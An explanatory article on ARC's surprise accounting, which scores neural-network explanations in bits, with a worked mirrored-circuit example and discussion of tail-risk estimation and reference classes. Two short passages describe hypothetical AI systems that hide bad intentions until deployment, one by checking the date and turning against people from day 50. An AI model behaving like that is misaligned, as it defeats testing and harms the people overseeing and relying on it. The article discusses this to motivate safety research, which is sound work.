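# Surprise accounting: judging explanations of neural networks in bits rather than by whether people can read them

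## Why anyone wants an explanation that yields a probability

Surprise accounting is a method for scoring explanations of neural networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organization, proposed it in 2024. The score is the bits of coincidence that remain given the explanation, plus the bits the explanation itself uses, and a lower total is better. The score does not depend on whether people can read the explanation. This is unusual, since most researchers who study the insides of neural networks look for explanations that people can follow. ARC does not require readability because it wants probabilities for outputs that are too rare to find by testing.

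Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, founded ARC in 2021, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Alignment Research Center*. ARC's stated mission is to align future machine learning systems with human interests. Its researchers reject an algorithm as soon as they see a plausible way it could eventually fail, which partly explains their interest in one-in-a-billion events. ARC has also produced most of the writing on surprise accounting.

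### How often a network does something

A neural network is a long calculation. Its weights are numbers that are adjusted during training and then stay fixed. Its activations are the intermediate results, which change with the input. For example, a neuron might have two inputs, *a* and *b*, with weights +1 and −1. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. If *a* = 5 and *b* = 3, the activation is 2. If the inputs are swapped, it is 0. The networks in ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained models, have between 8 and 1,408 parameters (the weights and any other trained numbers), while large language models have billions.

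How often the made-up neuron produces a positive number depends on the input distribution, which is the set of possible inputs with a probability for each. The output is positive half the time if *a* and *b* are independent draws from the same bell curve, and every time if *a* is always larger than *b*.

ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* applies the same question to a powerful AI engineering assistant. The assistant is a network M that takes a project description x, drawn from a distribution D, and suggests an action. A detector C returns 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm (the example is a doomsday device) and 0 otherwise. The goal is to estimate the probability that C(M(x)) = 1. ARC says it does not know how to build a good enough detector, but the estimation problem makes sense for any C that someone can write down. A tail probability is one so small that no feasible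 number of runs would produce the output even once.

### What a million clean runs can show

The usual way to estimate a probability like this is to run the network on N random inputs and count how often the output occurs. This works well for common outputs. If an output occurs 30% of the time, an estimate from 10,000 runs will be within about one percentage point of the true probability 95% of the time.

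When an output is so rare that its count is zero, the sample only supports an upper bound on its probability. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) derives this bound. If the output has probability p on each run, then N independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately ln(20)/N, or 2.996/N. After N runs without the output, p is therefore below about 3/N with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback) describes it as very accurate for large N.

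So a million clean runs put the probability below about three in a million. If the true probability is one in a billion, the bad output has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in those runs, so the tester will almost certainly see the same clean record that a perfectly safe network would produce. Lowering the bound to one in a billion takes three billion clean runs. Measuring the rate to within about 10% takes about a hundred occurrences, which means a hundred billion runs.

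Instead of drawing inputs at random, testers can have a red team search for bad ones, and developers can then train the network until those inputs stop causing trouble. ARC worries that the space of inputs is too large to search thoroughly, and that a failed search doesn't show how close it came to succeeding. It proposes treating the red team as a random process that generates inputs, and estimating how likely that process is to produce a catastrophic one. This is again a tail probability, but with a distribution D that makes bad inputs more likely.

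Whether a one-in-a-billion chance matters depends on how many times the network runs. At that rate, a system that handled a billion requests a day would produce the output about once a day on average, and the chance of at least one on any given day would be 63%. ARC makes the related point that a system hiding bad intentions will normally spend longer in deployment than in training, so a small constant chance of misbehaving could be low enough that it never misbehaves in training but high enough that it eventually does in deployment.

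The inputs can also change, which is a harder problem. Mark Xu, a researcher at ARC, discussed an extreme case with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. An AI system checks the date every day and turns against people from day 50 on. Training covers only the days up to 40, but deployment runs to day 60. The probability of the bad output is exactly zero on the training distribution, so no number of runs will reveal the problem, and a perfect estimate for that distribution would also be zero. A better estimator helps only if someone also picks a better input distribution D. ARC suggests adding noise to the training inputs, or using whatever process a red team uses to make up new ones. It concedes that neither would catch a system waiting for one specific input that the testers cannot produce. Examining the calculation itself could still reveal the date check, and Xu bases his hope on that.

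### Circuits, proofs and heuristic explanations

Knowing how a network works inside can sometimes replace a huge number of runs. Eric Neyman's *ARC progress update* (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose the detector fires only when three independent conditions hold at once, and each holds one time in a million. The probability that it fires is then one in a million cubed, or 10^−18. Checking the conditions one at a time takes millions of runs, whereas waiting for all three to hold together would take about 10^18. But someone first needs an account of the network that shows the detector has this three-part form and that the conditions are independent.

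Most people in the field would explain a network using circuit-level interpretability, which describes it through features that a person can name and the connections between them. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* borrows an example from Chris Olah and colleagues in which a five-by-five grid of weights connects a curve-detecting neuron early in the network to another one later on. A person can look at the grid and see how the early detector feeds the late one. But this guarantees nothing about the late detector, because some other neuron (ARC imagines an "anti-early curve detector") could cancel the signal. In practice, researchers assume that there is no such neuron until somebody finds one. Such explanations also work only where people can make sense of the network's concepts, a limit that ARC stresses in a later research update.

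A formal proof cannot leave that sort of gap. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others, with ARC's support, trained a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) on a simple algorithmic task and proved lower bounds on its accuracy. The longest proof checks every possible input and gives the tightest possible bound. The shortest establishes only that accuracy is at least 0%. Proofs that use the network's structure fall in between, with shorter proofs giving looser bounds.

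ARC liked this work but doesn't think proofs will scale to large networks. A proof has to put a worst-case limit on every interaction between parts of the network, including those incidental to the behavior in question, and the resulting error terms loosen the bound. It is also hard to prove that something lacks structure, and mathematicians have not managed to do so for the digits of π.

They can still answer questions about those digits, such as how often 0 appears. The sensible guess is 1/10, since there are ten digits and no known reason for π to favor any of them. ARC calls this kind of reasoning a heuristic explanation. You assume no structure except what someone has pointed out, then make a best guess. The guess is *defeasible*, meaning a later discovery can overturn it. ARC also wrote a heuristic explanation of the small transformer from the proofs work, approximating the error terms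 instead of bounding them, and reports estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' lower bounds. This is encouraging, but it is a result for one small network, whose accuracy anyone could have measured by running the network.

### The presumption of independence

These guesses rely mainly on the presumption of independence. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) state it as a rule: if you have estimates for P(A) and P(B) but don't know how A and B are related, you estimate the probability of both as P(A) × P(B). Terence Tao called this the "basic heuristic" in 2012. Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), sketches how an algorithm could apply it to a large calculation by first treating all the pieces as independent, then correcting the estimate for each dependency that someone points out.

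Twin primes, which are pairs of primes two apart, such as 11 and 13, show both the strength and the weakness of the rule. A random number up to N is prime with probability roughly 1/ln N, so if "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both hold with probability 1/(ln N)². Near 10,000 that is about 1 in 100, which predicts about one pair between 10,000 and 10,100. The known dependencies between the two events (for instance, if x is an odd prime then x + 2 is odd as well) raise the estimate by about 30%. That range contains four pairs, starting at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091. This is somewhat more than expected, but counts over short ranges vary by chance.

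The same argument applied to x and x + 1 predicts just as many pairs of primes, and assigns probability 1 to there being infinitely many. This is false, because one of any two neighboring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their probabilities cover the uncertainty from chance but not the possibility that someone has overlooked a connection. They also warn that a valid new argument can sometimes make an estimate worse.

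This caveat matters a lot for tail probabilities. In an illustration from ARC, a detector fires when an action is "too large" in 20 directions at once, and each direction has a matching feature in the network that is active 1 time in 100. Multiplying the 20 probabilities gives 10^−40. If the features always switched on together, the right answer would be 1/100. The difference of 38 orders of magnitude comes entirely from the presumption of independence, so a tiny estimate is only as reliable as the search for connections behind it.

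### Surprise in bits

To compare explanations, it helps to have a unit for how badly an event fits the probability someone gave it. An event with probability p has a surprise of log2(1/p) bits. A fair coin landing heads has a surprise of log2(2) = 1 bit, and a one-in-a-billion event has a surprise of about 30 bits. Surprise depends on what a person knows. If a digit of π turns out to be 0, the surprise is log2(10), or about 3.3 bits, for someone who gave it probability 1/10, and zero for someone who had already computed it. Probabilities of independent events multiply, so their surprises add, and ten heads in a row have a total surprise of 10 bits.

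### Deducing a number and inferring one

In its more recent work, ARC uses the term "mechanistic estimates", which it describes as essentially another name for heuristic explanations, with the emphasis on the number they produce. A mechanistic estimate deduces that number from the network's structure, whereas a sampled estimate infers it from runs of the network, assuming that other runs would be similar.

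An example from ARC shows the difference. The task is to estimate the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120. Before any calculation, the best guess is 20 × 4.5 = 90. The sixth decimal digit of √101 is 5, so the mechanistic estimate replaces one 4.5 with 5, which gives 90.5. Someone who treated that digit as a sample of the twenty would estimate 100.

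Neyman applies the same rule to networks. Suppose a network outputs 1 on a hundred tested inputs, and nothing known about its structure explains why. A mechanistic estimator counts those hundred inputs as settled and keeps its default guess for every other input. The rule guards against a network that behaves well on the inputs people check and badly elsewhere, though any ordinary tester would take a hundred identical results as strong evidence. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by an ARC researcher, extends the rule to the network's parts, so an estimator can't treat two neurons as correlated just because they moved together on 100 samples. The estimator may still run the network on random inputs, but it may not extrapolate from the results. The researcher concedes that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic".

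A mechanistic estimate isn't necessarily a good one. ARC notes that if a network has to choose one of ten numbers, "10% accurate" is a mechanistic estimate that requires no analysis. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, with suitable advice about a network's structure, mechanistic estimates can do at least as well as sampling for the same compute.

ARC differs from most interpretability research in the form it expects that advice to take. Neyman expects that the structures inside neural networks will generally be far too complex for a person to understand in full. He imagines an explanation in a formal language, possibly as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, from which an algorithm computes a number. Many people would hesitate to call that understanding. But whether an explanation must be legible to count as understanding is a separate question from whether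 it must be legible to yield a tail probability.

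## How surprise accounting scores an explanation

Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, introduced surprise accounting in a post in June 2024. In the formula for the score, the phenomenon is whatever the network does that needs explaining:

Total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the phenomenon given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation covers what you had to notice about the network to state the explanation. Each thing you noticed could have turned out differently, so it adds surprise to the score. If a logic gate could equally have been an AND or an OR, noticing that it is an OR adds one bit. ARC also describes this part as the number of free parameters in the explanation, meaning the settings someone had to fill in to make it fit.

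The surprise of the phenomenon given the explanation is the surprise that remains once you have the explanation. To calculate it, you work out how likely the phenomenon was to happen by chance, using only the information in the explanation, and convert that probability to bits.

Suppose a network has memorized yes-or-no answers to 1,000 questions. An empty explanation uses 0 bits but leaves all 1,000 answers as unpredictable as coin flips, for a total of 1,000 bits. A lookup table of the answers leaves nothing unexplained but takes 1,000 bits to specify, so its total is the same. A short rule that predicted most of the answers would have a lower total. ARC accepts a lookup table as a good enough explanation if no other explanation has a lower total.

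### Why proofs lack a common unit

ARC compares the two parts of the score to the length of a proof and the tightness of the bound it proves. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured both for the small transformer that ARC later explained heuristically. The transformer reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and outputs the largest. The researchers measured length mainly by the number of floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) a computer needs to carry out the proof, and tightness as the proven lower bound on accuracy divided by the true accuracy.

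The longest proof covers 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million. It takes roughly 2⁴⁷ operations and gives an average accuracy of 99.92% over 151 trained copies of the network. A second proof uses the fact that the network splits into a few separate paths. It takes 2²⁵ operations, about four million times fewer, and guarantees 95.3% accuracy on average. A third proof uses more of what the researchers had learned about the weights and takes 2²¹ operations, but guarantees 70.2%.

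It is hard to say whether the second proof or the third is the better explanation. The third is sixteen times shorter but 25 percentage points looser, and there is no way to convert operations into percentage points. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes shortness and tightness as being in tension, and says a good explanation should improve on the best trade-offs available. That standard can rank two proofs when one is both shorter and tighter, but not when one is shorter and the other is tighter.

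Surprise accounting avoids this problem because both of its parts are in bits and can be added. The comparison with proofs is loose, though. The bits measure coincidences, so an explanation that takes a week of computing to use can score as well as one that takes a second.

### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

ARC's worked example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is, and a NOT gate flips its single input. In the top half, four gates combine the eight inputs in pairs, two gates combine those four results, and one gate combines the last two. The bottom half has the same shape and uses the same eight inputs. A final OR gate combines the outputs of the two halves, and some wires have NOT gates on them.

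The arrangement of gates looks random, but the circuit outputs TRUE on all 2^8 = 256 possible inputs. This is the phenomenon to explain.

With no explanation, each output is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so each TRUE has a surprise of one bit. The total is 0 + 256 = 256 bits.

The simplest observation is that the last gate is an OR, which takes one bit to state. Three of the four input combinations to an OR gate give TRUE, so the probability of TRUE rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Each output now has a surprise of log2(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits. The total is 1 + 256 × log2(1/0.75) ≈ 107.25 bits.

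The next step is to compare each wire entering a gate in the top half with the matching wire in the bottom half. Eight of these pairs enter the first layer of gates, four enter the second and two enter the third. The two wires entering the final OR gate make one more pair, for 15 in all. In each of the first eight pairs, exactly one wire has a NOT gate. In each of the other seven, either both wires have one or neither does. Each pair could equally well have been the same or different, so specifying this pattern takes 15 bits, which brings the explanation's total to 16 bits.

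The NOT gates make the two wires in each of the first eight pairs carry opposite values, so their correlation is −1 (unrelated wires would have a correlation of 0). How much of this correlation remains after the next gate depends on the gate types, which are not yet part of the explanation. ARC therefore treats every gate before the final OR as a random choice between AND and OR, and calculates that the correlation halves at each layer. ARC leaves the precise argument as an exercise.

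In the argument, a top gate receives *a* and *b*, and a bottom gate receives NOT *a* and NOT *b*. If one gate is an AND and the other an OR, their outputs are always opposite, so the correlation stays at −1. If the gates match, their outputs are never both TRUE when both gates are ANDs, and are both TRUE half the time when both are ORs. Averaged over these two cases, both outputs are TRUE a quarter of the time, as with two unrelated coin flips, so the correlation is 0. Matching and differing gates are equally likely, so the overall correlation is halfway between −1 and 0, or −0.5.

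At the second layer, a correlation of −0.5 becomes −0.5625 if the gates differ and +0.0625 if they match. These average to −0.25, so the correlation halves again, and after the third layer it is −0.125.

The final OR gate outputs FALSE only if both halves are FALSE. If the halves were uncorrelated, both would be FALSE with probability 0.25, but their correlation of −0.125 lowers this by an eighth, to 0.21875. The gate therefore outputs TRUE with probability 0.78125, and the total is 16 + 256 × log2(1/0.78125) ≈ 107.17 bits.

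The last pattern is in the AND and OR gates. The two halves have 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 pairs of matching gates, and each pair contains one AND and one OR. Noting this adds another 7 bits to the explanation. Because the gates in every pair differ, the two halves stay exactly opposite to the end, by De Morgan's laws: NOT (*a* AND *b*) is the same as (NOT *a*) OR (NOT *b*). The bottom half is therefore the negation of the top half, and a statement or its negation is always TRUE. Nothing remains to explain, so the total is 23 + 0 = 23 bits.

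| What the explanation includes | Surprise of the explanation | Chance of TRUE on each input | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 0.75 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Final OR gate and NOT pattern | 16 | 0.78125 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| All of the above and AND/OR pattern | 23 | 1 | 0 | 23 |

### Small gains and decisive ones

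The NOT pattern adds 15 bits to the total and removes about 15.08, so it lowers the total by less than a tenth of a bit. The AND/OR pattern is useless without it, though, so someone who kept only the findings that clearly lowered the score might throw away one they needed. If you know nothing about the NOT gates, each wire is as likely to be flipped as not, and knowing that the gates differ doesn't tell you whether the two halves tend to agree. The probability of TRUE stays at 0.75, and the 7 bits for the AND/OR pattern raise the total to 114.25. Once the NOT pattern is known, adding those 7 bits removes all of the remaining 91 bits.

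This flat stretch is avoidable, however. ARC starts comparing the halves at the inputs, but the same rules also work backwards from the output, and in that order every step lowers the score by at least a bit. After noticing the final OR gate, the next step is to notice that the two wires entering it match (both have a NOT gate or neither does) and that the two gates feeding it are an AND and an OR. This takes two more bits. With random inputs, the AND is FALSE three-quarters of the time and the OR a quarter of the time, so both are FALSE with probability 3/16. The total falls to 3 + 256 × log2(16/13), or about 79.7 bits. Adding the same facts about the next layer back brings it to 68.0, and the layer before that to 66.1. The eight pairs of input wires then bring it to 23.

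Most of the explanations along the way are not proofs. Noticing the final OR gate more than halves the total, but it doesn't prove that the output is always TRUE, because an OR gate can still output FALSE. The 23-bit explanation happens to be a proof, but ARC says the best explanation won't always be one. It gives the example of a circuit that computes a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that the best anyone could expect to do is treat the output as random.

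ARC also asks whether any explanation could score below 23 bits. Hilton built the circuit by choosing the gates in the top half at random, making a negated copy for the bottom half, and joining the two with an OR. He concluded that there was no more structure to exploit, barring a fluke or an accidental redundancy. (ARC's general test is to compare the total with the amount of optimization that went into producing the phenomenon.)

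But an explanation can also have less surprise if it uses less structure. For example, the last pair of gates before the final OR can be an AND and an OR, but they can also both be ORs, since (*a* OR *b*) OR (NOT *a* OR NOT *b*) is always TRUE as well. Only two ANDs would give a different result. We therefore only have to specify that the gates are not both ANDs, which has probability 3/4 and so a surprise of 0.415 bits instead of 1.

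The same reduction applies to the other six pairs of gates, except that the combination to rule out is two ORs if there is an odd number of NOTs between that gate and the output. The seven pairs then take about 2.9 bits instead of 7, and the total falls to about 18.9 bits. The explanation still proves that the circuit always outputs TRUE. The reduction is small, but it was possible even in a toy circuit whose designer knew every gate, so it's hard to be sure that a score is the lowest possible.

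### Paying once for each coincidence

ARC informally describes the explanation's surprise as the number of times the explanation just "worked out" for no apparent reason. One reader objected to this wording because "how many times" could mean "on how many inputs", and because they didn't see what it would mean for an explanation to hold for a reason. They suggested asking how many things must be true of the circuit for the explanation to describe it.

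Hilton agreed that this was clearer for the worked example. He had written "for no apparent reason" because explanations can contain redundancy. If you have already explained the output of some part of a circuit, you shouldn't count the surprise again when you check that output in a particular case.

For example, suppose you have already accounted for the surprise of the AND/OR pattern and know that the top half contains three ANDs and four ORs. If you then find four ANDs and three ORs in the bottom half, this adds no surprise, because it follows from what you have already accounted for. To someone without the explanation, it might be a coincidence worth recording. So the surprise of an explanation is the surprise of all its claims taken together. Adding up their separate surprises gives the right answer only when none of the claims makes another more likely.

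### Are the 256 outputs independent?

Redundancy is a bigger problem for the other part of the score. Multiplying log2(1/p) by 256 treats the outputs as independent given the explanation, so seeing TRUE on 255 inputs would not change the probability of TRUE on the last one. This is the presumption of independence again, applied to different inputs of the same circuit.

ARC makes the same assumption in other problems, such as estimating what fraction of the numbers up to 2^30 have an even number of prime factors. It treats the answers for different numbers as "subjectively uncorrelated", which roughly means that a smart gambler with limited computing power would not change a bet on one number after learning the answer for another. Nobody has proved that the answers behave this way. ARC holds that if they don't, some further argument exists that would correct the estimate.

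The assumption is false for the circuit. One sign of this is that the score depends on how many input combinations you count. Suppose someone adds a ninth input that isn't connected to anything, which raises the number of combinations to 512. The empty explanation now scores 512 bits and the final OR gate explanation scores 213.5, although the circuit does what it did before. The NOT pattern, which was barely worth including, now saves about 15 bits. Only the 23-bit total stays the same, because outputs that are certain add no surprise however many there are.

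ARC's assumptions about the gates also limit how surprising the phenomenon can be. The circuit has 15 AND or OR gates, and 30 wires that may or may not have a NOT gate, so there are 2^45 equally likely circuits of this shape. If at least one of them always outputs TRUE, the probability of that behavior is at least 1 in 2^45. Its surprise is then at most 45 bits, far below the 256 bits that the score assigns.

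The exact figure is much lower still. Take a pair of matching wires from the two halves, and let q be the probability that they are never both FALSE. For the input wires, q is 1/2, because this happens only when exactly one of them has a NOT gate. Now send two such pairs of wires through a pair of gates:

- If both gates are ORs, their outputs are never both FALSE as long as at least one of the two pairs of wires has the property, which has probability 2q − q².
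- If one gate is an AND and the other an OR, both pairs of wires need the property, which has probability q².
- If both gates are ANDs, their outputs can always both be FALSE.

The mixed case is twice as likely as either of the others, so the new probability is (q² + 2q)/4. Random NOT gates between the layers don't change this, by symmetry. The probability starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.3125, 0.181 and 0.098 over the three layers. Nearly one in ten circuits that end in an OR gate therefore always output TRUE. Circuits that end in an AND gate never do, so about 1 in 20 of all circuits always output TRUE, and an exact calculation gives a surprise of about 4.3 bits.

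*Steelmanning heuristic arguments* describes this kind of failure. When a property must hold on every input, it can be enormously wrong to estimate how often random circuits have it from how often random functions do, where a random function's outputs are all chosen by chance. Here that estimate is 1 in 2^256, but the true figure is about 1 in 20.

The 256 bits are therefore the surprise of someone who considers each input separately and uses only the structure an explanation has pointed out. Without that restriction, an empty explanation would score 4.3 bits and beat the 23-bit proof, even though it doesn't explain why this particular circuit always outputs TRUE. The mirror pattern scores well only because the method assigns so many bits to unexplained outputs.

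ARC expects a further argument to exist when the outputs are not really independent, and for this circuit the layer-by-layer count is such an argument. The count is short because each half of the circuit uses each input only once. In a trained network, many neurons share the same inputs, so there is usually no such shortcut, and treating the inputs separately may be the only feasible calculation.

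## What is compressed, and against which expectations

A lower score is better in surprise accounting, but the goal is to explain why the network behaves as it does, not to find the shortest program that behaves the same way. For the circuit that always outputs TRUE, that program is "output TRUE". It reproduces all 256 outputs, but it would do the same for any other circuit that always outputs TRUE, so it doesn't explain why this one does.

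Like a lookup table, this program doesn't bring the total below that of an empty explanation. Without looking at the gates, you could only find out that the program is right by checking all 256 outputs. With the mirror pattern, you can reach the same conclusion from the gates using 23 bits.

### Older ways of counting bits

One reader asked Hilton how surprise accounting differs from the minimum description length principle, a rule for choosing a model of some data. You add the bits needed to describe the model to the bits needed to describe the data given the model, and choose the model with the lowest total.

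Hilton replied that the same basic idea motivates both surprise accounting and minimum description length, but that they solve different problems. If the data are the 256 inputs with their outputs, minimum description length would replace the circuit with one that ignores its inputs (or with *x* OR NOT *x*, if the model has to consist of gates). A heuristic explanation has to keep the original circuit and account for what it does.

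ARC also calls the total very similar to the Bayesian information criterion, a score that statisticians use to choose between probabilistic models. The score gets worse as the model makes the data less probable and as more numbers are fitted to the data. Each fitted number adds half of log2(*n*) bits, where *n* is the number of data points, so with 256 data points it adds 4 bits. If a model's only fitted number is the probability of TRUE, the best fit is 1 and the total score is 4 bits. Using this criterion would also lead to choosing "output TRUE". It is also hard to apply to AlgZoo's networks, because their inputs are drawn from a bell curve and so there is no fixed number of data points to put into the formula.

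Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. A string of all zeros has very low complexity, while a random string has complexity about equal to its length. For the string of 256 TRUEs, the shortest program is again trivial. The comparison is more useful if the string describes the circuit itself.

There are 2^45 equally likely circuits of this shape, so writing one down takes 45 bits. Someone who knows the mirror pattern only has to list the 7 gates and 14 wires in the top half, plus one bit for whether the two wires entering the final gate both have a NOT. That takes 22 bits, leaving aside the fixed length of the instructions for rebuilding the rest. The saving is 23 bits, the same number that surprise accounting counts for the explanation. The two numbers match because both follow from the fact that only 1 in 2^23 circuits of this shape has the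 pattern.

A compressor benefits from every regularity in the circuit, whether or not it affects the output, but in surprise accounting, explanations score better when they use only the regularities the behavior depends on. Suppose the four gates in the first layer of the top half all happened to be ORs. A compressor could use this to save up to four more bits. In surprise accounting, mentioning it would raise the total from 23 to 27 bits, because the circuit would always output TRUE even if those gates were not all ORs.

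### Which circuits were possible

All these figures depend on what else the circuit could have been. The final OR gate adds one bit of surprise only if AND and OR were the only options and were equally likely. Hilton agreed that this assumption was somewhat arbitrary. He called the set of possible circuits behind it, here 2^45 equally likely circuits, a reference class.

A natural alternative is to allow every possible two-input gate. There are 16, one for each way of assigning TRUE or FALSE to the four input combinations. AND and OR, with or without a NOT on either input, account for eight. The other eight include gates that check whether the inputs differ, gates that ignore one input, and gates that ignore both.

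In ARC's class, once you know a gate in the top half and its NOTs, only one of the eight options for the matching gate in the bottom half preserves the mirror pattern. Each pair therefore adds 3 bits of surprise, or 21 bits for the seven pairs. The final gate has to output TRUE whenever its inputs differ. Two of the eight options do this, so the final gate adds 2 bits, for a total of 23. In the wider class, only one of 16 options preserves the pattern for each matching gate, so each pair adds 4 bits. Four of the 16 options work for the final gate, so it still adds 2 bits, and the total rises to 30.

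| What the explanation includes | AND and OR, with optional NOTs | All 16 gates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 256 | 256 |
| Final gate gives TRUE in three cases out of four | 107.25 | 108.25 |
| Full mirror pattern | 23 | 30 |

The ranking stays the same here because the gaps are large, but a close ranking can easily change. In ARC's calculation, adding the NOT pattern to the final OR gate improved the score by less than a tenth of a bit. If each wire has a NOT with probability 1/3 instead of 1/2, two matching wires agree with probability 5/9 and differ with probability 4/9. The seven pairs that agree then contribute 0.85 bits each, and the eight that differ contribute 1.17 each. The NOT pattern now takes 15.3 bits to specify but still removes only 15.08, so the explanation that includes it scores worse than the one that doesn't.

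Kolmogorov complexity also depends on an arbitrary choice, the programming language. But changing the language changes the complexity of any string by at most a fixed number of bits, because one translator works for every string. The effect of changing the reference class has no such limit. For a mirrored circuit with 1,024 inputs, the explanation takes 3,071 bits in ARC's class and 4,094 bits in the wider one.

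Someone could also choose a reference class in which the explanation takes no bits. If the class contains only circuits built by Hilton's method (a random top half, a negated copy and a final OR), every circuit in it has the mirror pattern, so noticing the pattern adds no bits and the total is 0. This seems like cheating, because the choice of class already assumes the pattern that the explanation was supposed to identify. To prevent it, you would have to add bits for choosing an unusual class, and that requires some prior view of which classes are unusual.

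The choice isn't always a matter of convention. Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, estimates the number of valid Sudoku grids in two ways. A valid grid has every digit from 1 to 9 exactly once in each row, column and three-by-three box. If you start from all possible grids of digits, a given row is valid about once in 1,070 grids, a surprise of 10.1 bits. If you start from grids whose boxes are already valid, the row is valid about once in 350, or 8.5 bits. The second starting point uses more of what we know about Sudoku. Wu then treats the remaining constraints as independent and estimates 0.00003 valid grids from the first starting point and about 15,000 from the second. The true number is about 7 × 10^21, so even the second estimate is too low by nearly 18 orders of magnitude.

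The same difficulty affects ARC's scores for trained networks. The smallest AlgZoo network that ARC scored has 10 parameters and identifies the smaller of two numbers, with an error rate of about 1 in 13,000. ARC's explanation takes about 40 bits. Of these, 14 come from checking the signs of the parameters and whether four of them are larger or smaller than 1 in magnitude. Another 4 come from comparing pairs of coefficients in different regions of the input space. The remaining 22 come from finding that two more pairs are equal to within about 1 part in 2^11.

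Counting one bit for each sign assumes that plus and minus were equally likely, independently of the other signs. Even then, the 14 bits should arguably be 13, because swapping the network's two internal neurons doesn't change what it does, so two of the 2^14 possible results describe the same network. The 22 bits for the near-equalities depend much more on the reference class. Near-equalities would be a remarkable coincidence in a network with random weights, but training pushes the coefficients toward equality, so they might hardly be surprising among networks trained on this task.

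In 2024, Hilton said ARC was preparing a paper on this and related topics, but that "the core issue remains unresolved". He added that ARC wanted to allow explanations that use other reference classes or combine several, and perhaps "subjective" ones that don't correspond to any precise set of probabilities. He also said much of the accounting was still ambiguous or informal.

### Three ways to price an explanation

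Even with a fixed reference class, "the surprise of the explanation" could refer to at least three quantities. One is description length, the number of bits needed to write down the explanation for the estimator. Another is information gain, which measures how much more probable the explanation makes the features it mentions. A third is the amount of computation needed to get from the explanation to an estimate.

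Description length and information gain agree on ARC's circuit. The mirror pattern consists of 23 yes-or-no facts, each of which takes one bit to write down and halves the number of circuits that remain possible. The two measures differ for the mirrored circuit with 1,024 inputs, where one sentence describes the pattern ("the bottom half is the negation of the top half, and the last gate is an OR") but the information gain is 3,071 bits. They can also differ for a single gate. One reader pointed out that describing an arbitrary gate includes specifying which gate it is. With 15 gates, this adds about 3.9 bits to the description length but nothing to the information gain.

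A more serious problem with description length is that you can hide information in the estimator. Suppose an estimator assumes that a network's 1,000 activations are all independent unless the explanation specifies otherwise. There are 499,500 pairs, so an explanation with one yes-or-no entry for each pair takes 499,500 bits. A second estimator has a single switch that makes it track every pair, so the equivalent explanation takes one bit. Both estimators do the same calculation and give the same answer. In an extreme case, the switch could make the estimator return an answer that its designer has already stored. Measuring computation instead avoids part of this problem, since tracking every pair takes the same work however short the instruction is, but it still doesn't account for a stored answer.

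ARC's own practice is closest to information gain. In its tally for the 10-parameter network, rescaling the neurons and deducing the general form of the network's output add no bits, because both steps work the same way whatever the parameters are. ARC does count bits for looking at the actual parameters, because they could have been different.

The rule leaves out computing time, which ARC measures separately by comparing an estimate's mean squared error with the compute it uses. ARC considers this measure more relevant to estimating low probabilities and easier to work with. It has increasingly focused on matching the error of random sampling, and says it is less focused on achieving full understanding in the sense of surprise accounting.

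The second measure has its own version of the "output TRUE" problem. If the only question is a network's average output, the explanation can state that number and the estimator can repeat it. This doesn't help in surprise accounting, because stating a surprising number takes as many bits as it saves. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) avoids the problem by adding a second input, called the context, which changes the question. The estimator has to be accurate on average over random contexts, using one explanation whose length is at most proportional to the number of parameters, so storing a single answer is not enough.

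### Compressing the weights

ARC's recent work makes the reference class part of the explanation. It starts from an algorithm, described in ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, that estimates the average output of simple networks whose weights are drawn at random from a bell curve. The algorithm approximates the distribution of activations at each layer and tracks the most important ways it departs from a bell curve. In a trained network, other departures can become important, and the algorithm has no information about which ones to track.

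ARC suggests giving the estimator a more structured distribution, from which the trained weights look like a random draw. Suppose a layer has 256 × 256 = 65,536 weights, and training adds to their random initial values a pattern that 512 numbers can describe. The trained weights would be very unlikely under the original distribution but typical of "this pattern plus random noise". The explanation would then only have to supply the 512 numbers.

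This resembles a measure called sophistication. ARC informally describes a string's sophistication as the length of the shortest program that specifies a set containing the string, where the set captures most of the string's structure and the bits needed to pick the string out of the set look random. A completely random string has high Kolmogorov complexity but low sophistication, because "it's random" describes everything important about it. For the mirrored circuit, the set is all circuits with the mirror pattern, and the 22 bits that pick out this circuit look random.

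The structured distribution is an efficient compression of the weights, and ARC has outlined how an estimator could use one. You would first find a method that works, without any advice, for networks that nobody can efficiently compress. For a network with structure, the explanation would be a shorter program that quickly rebuilds the network and then runs it. The estimator would check that the program really does rebuild the network, then apply the first method to the program. If the program can't be compressed further, the estimate should be accurate. ARC hopes that any structure that could mislead the estimator would also make a shorter program possible.

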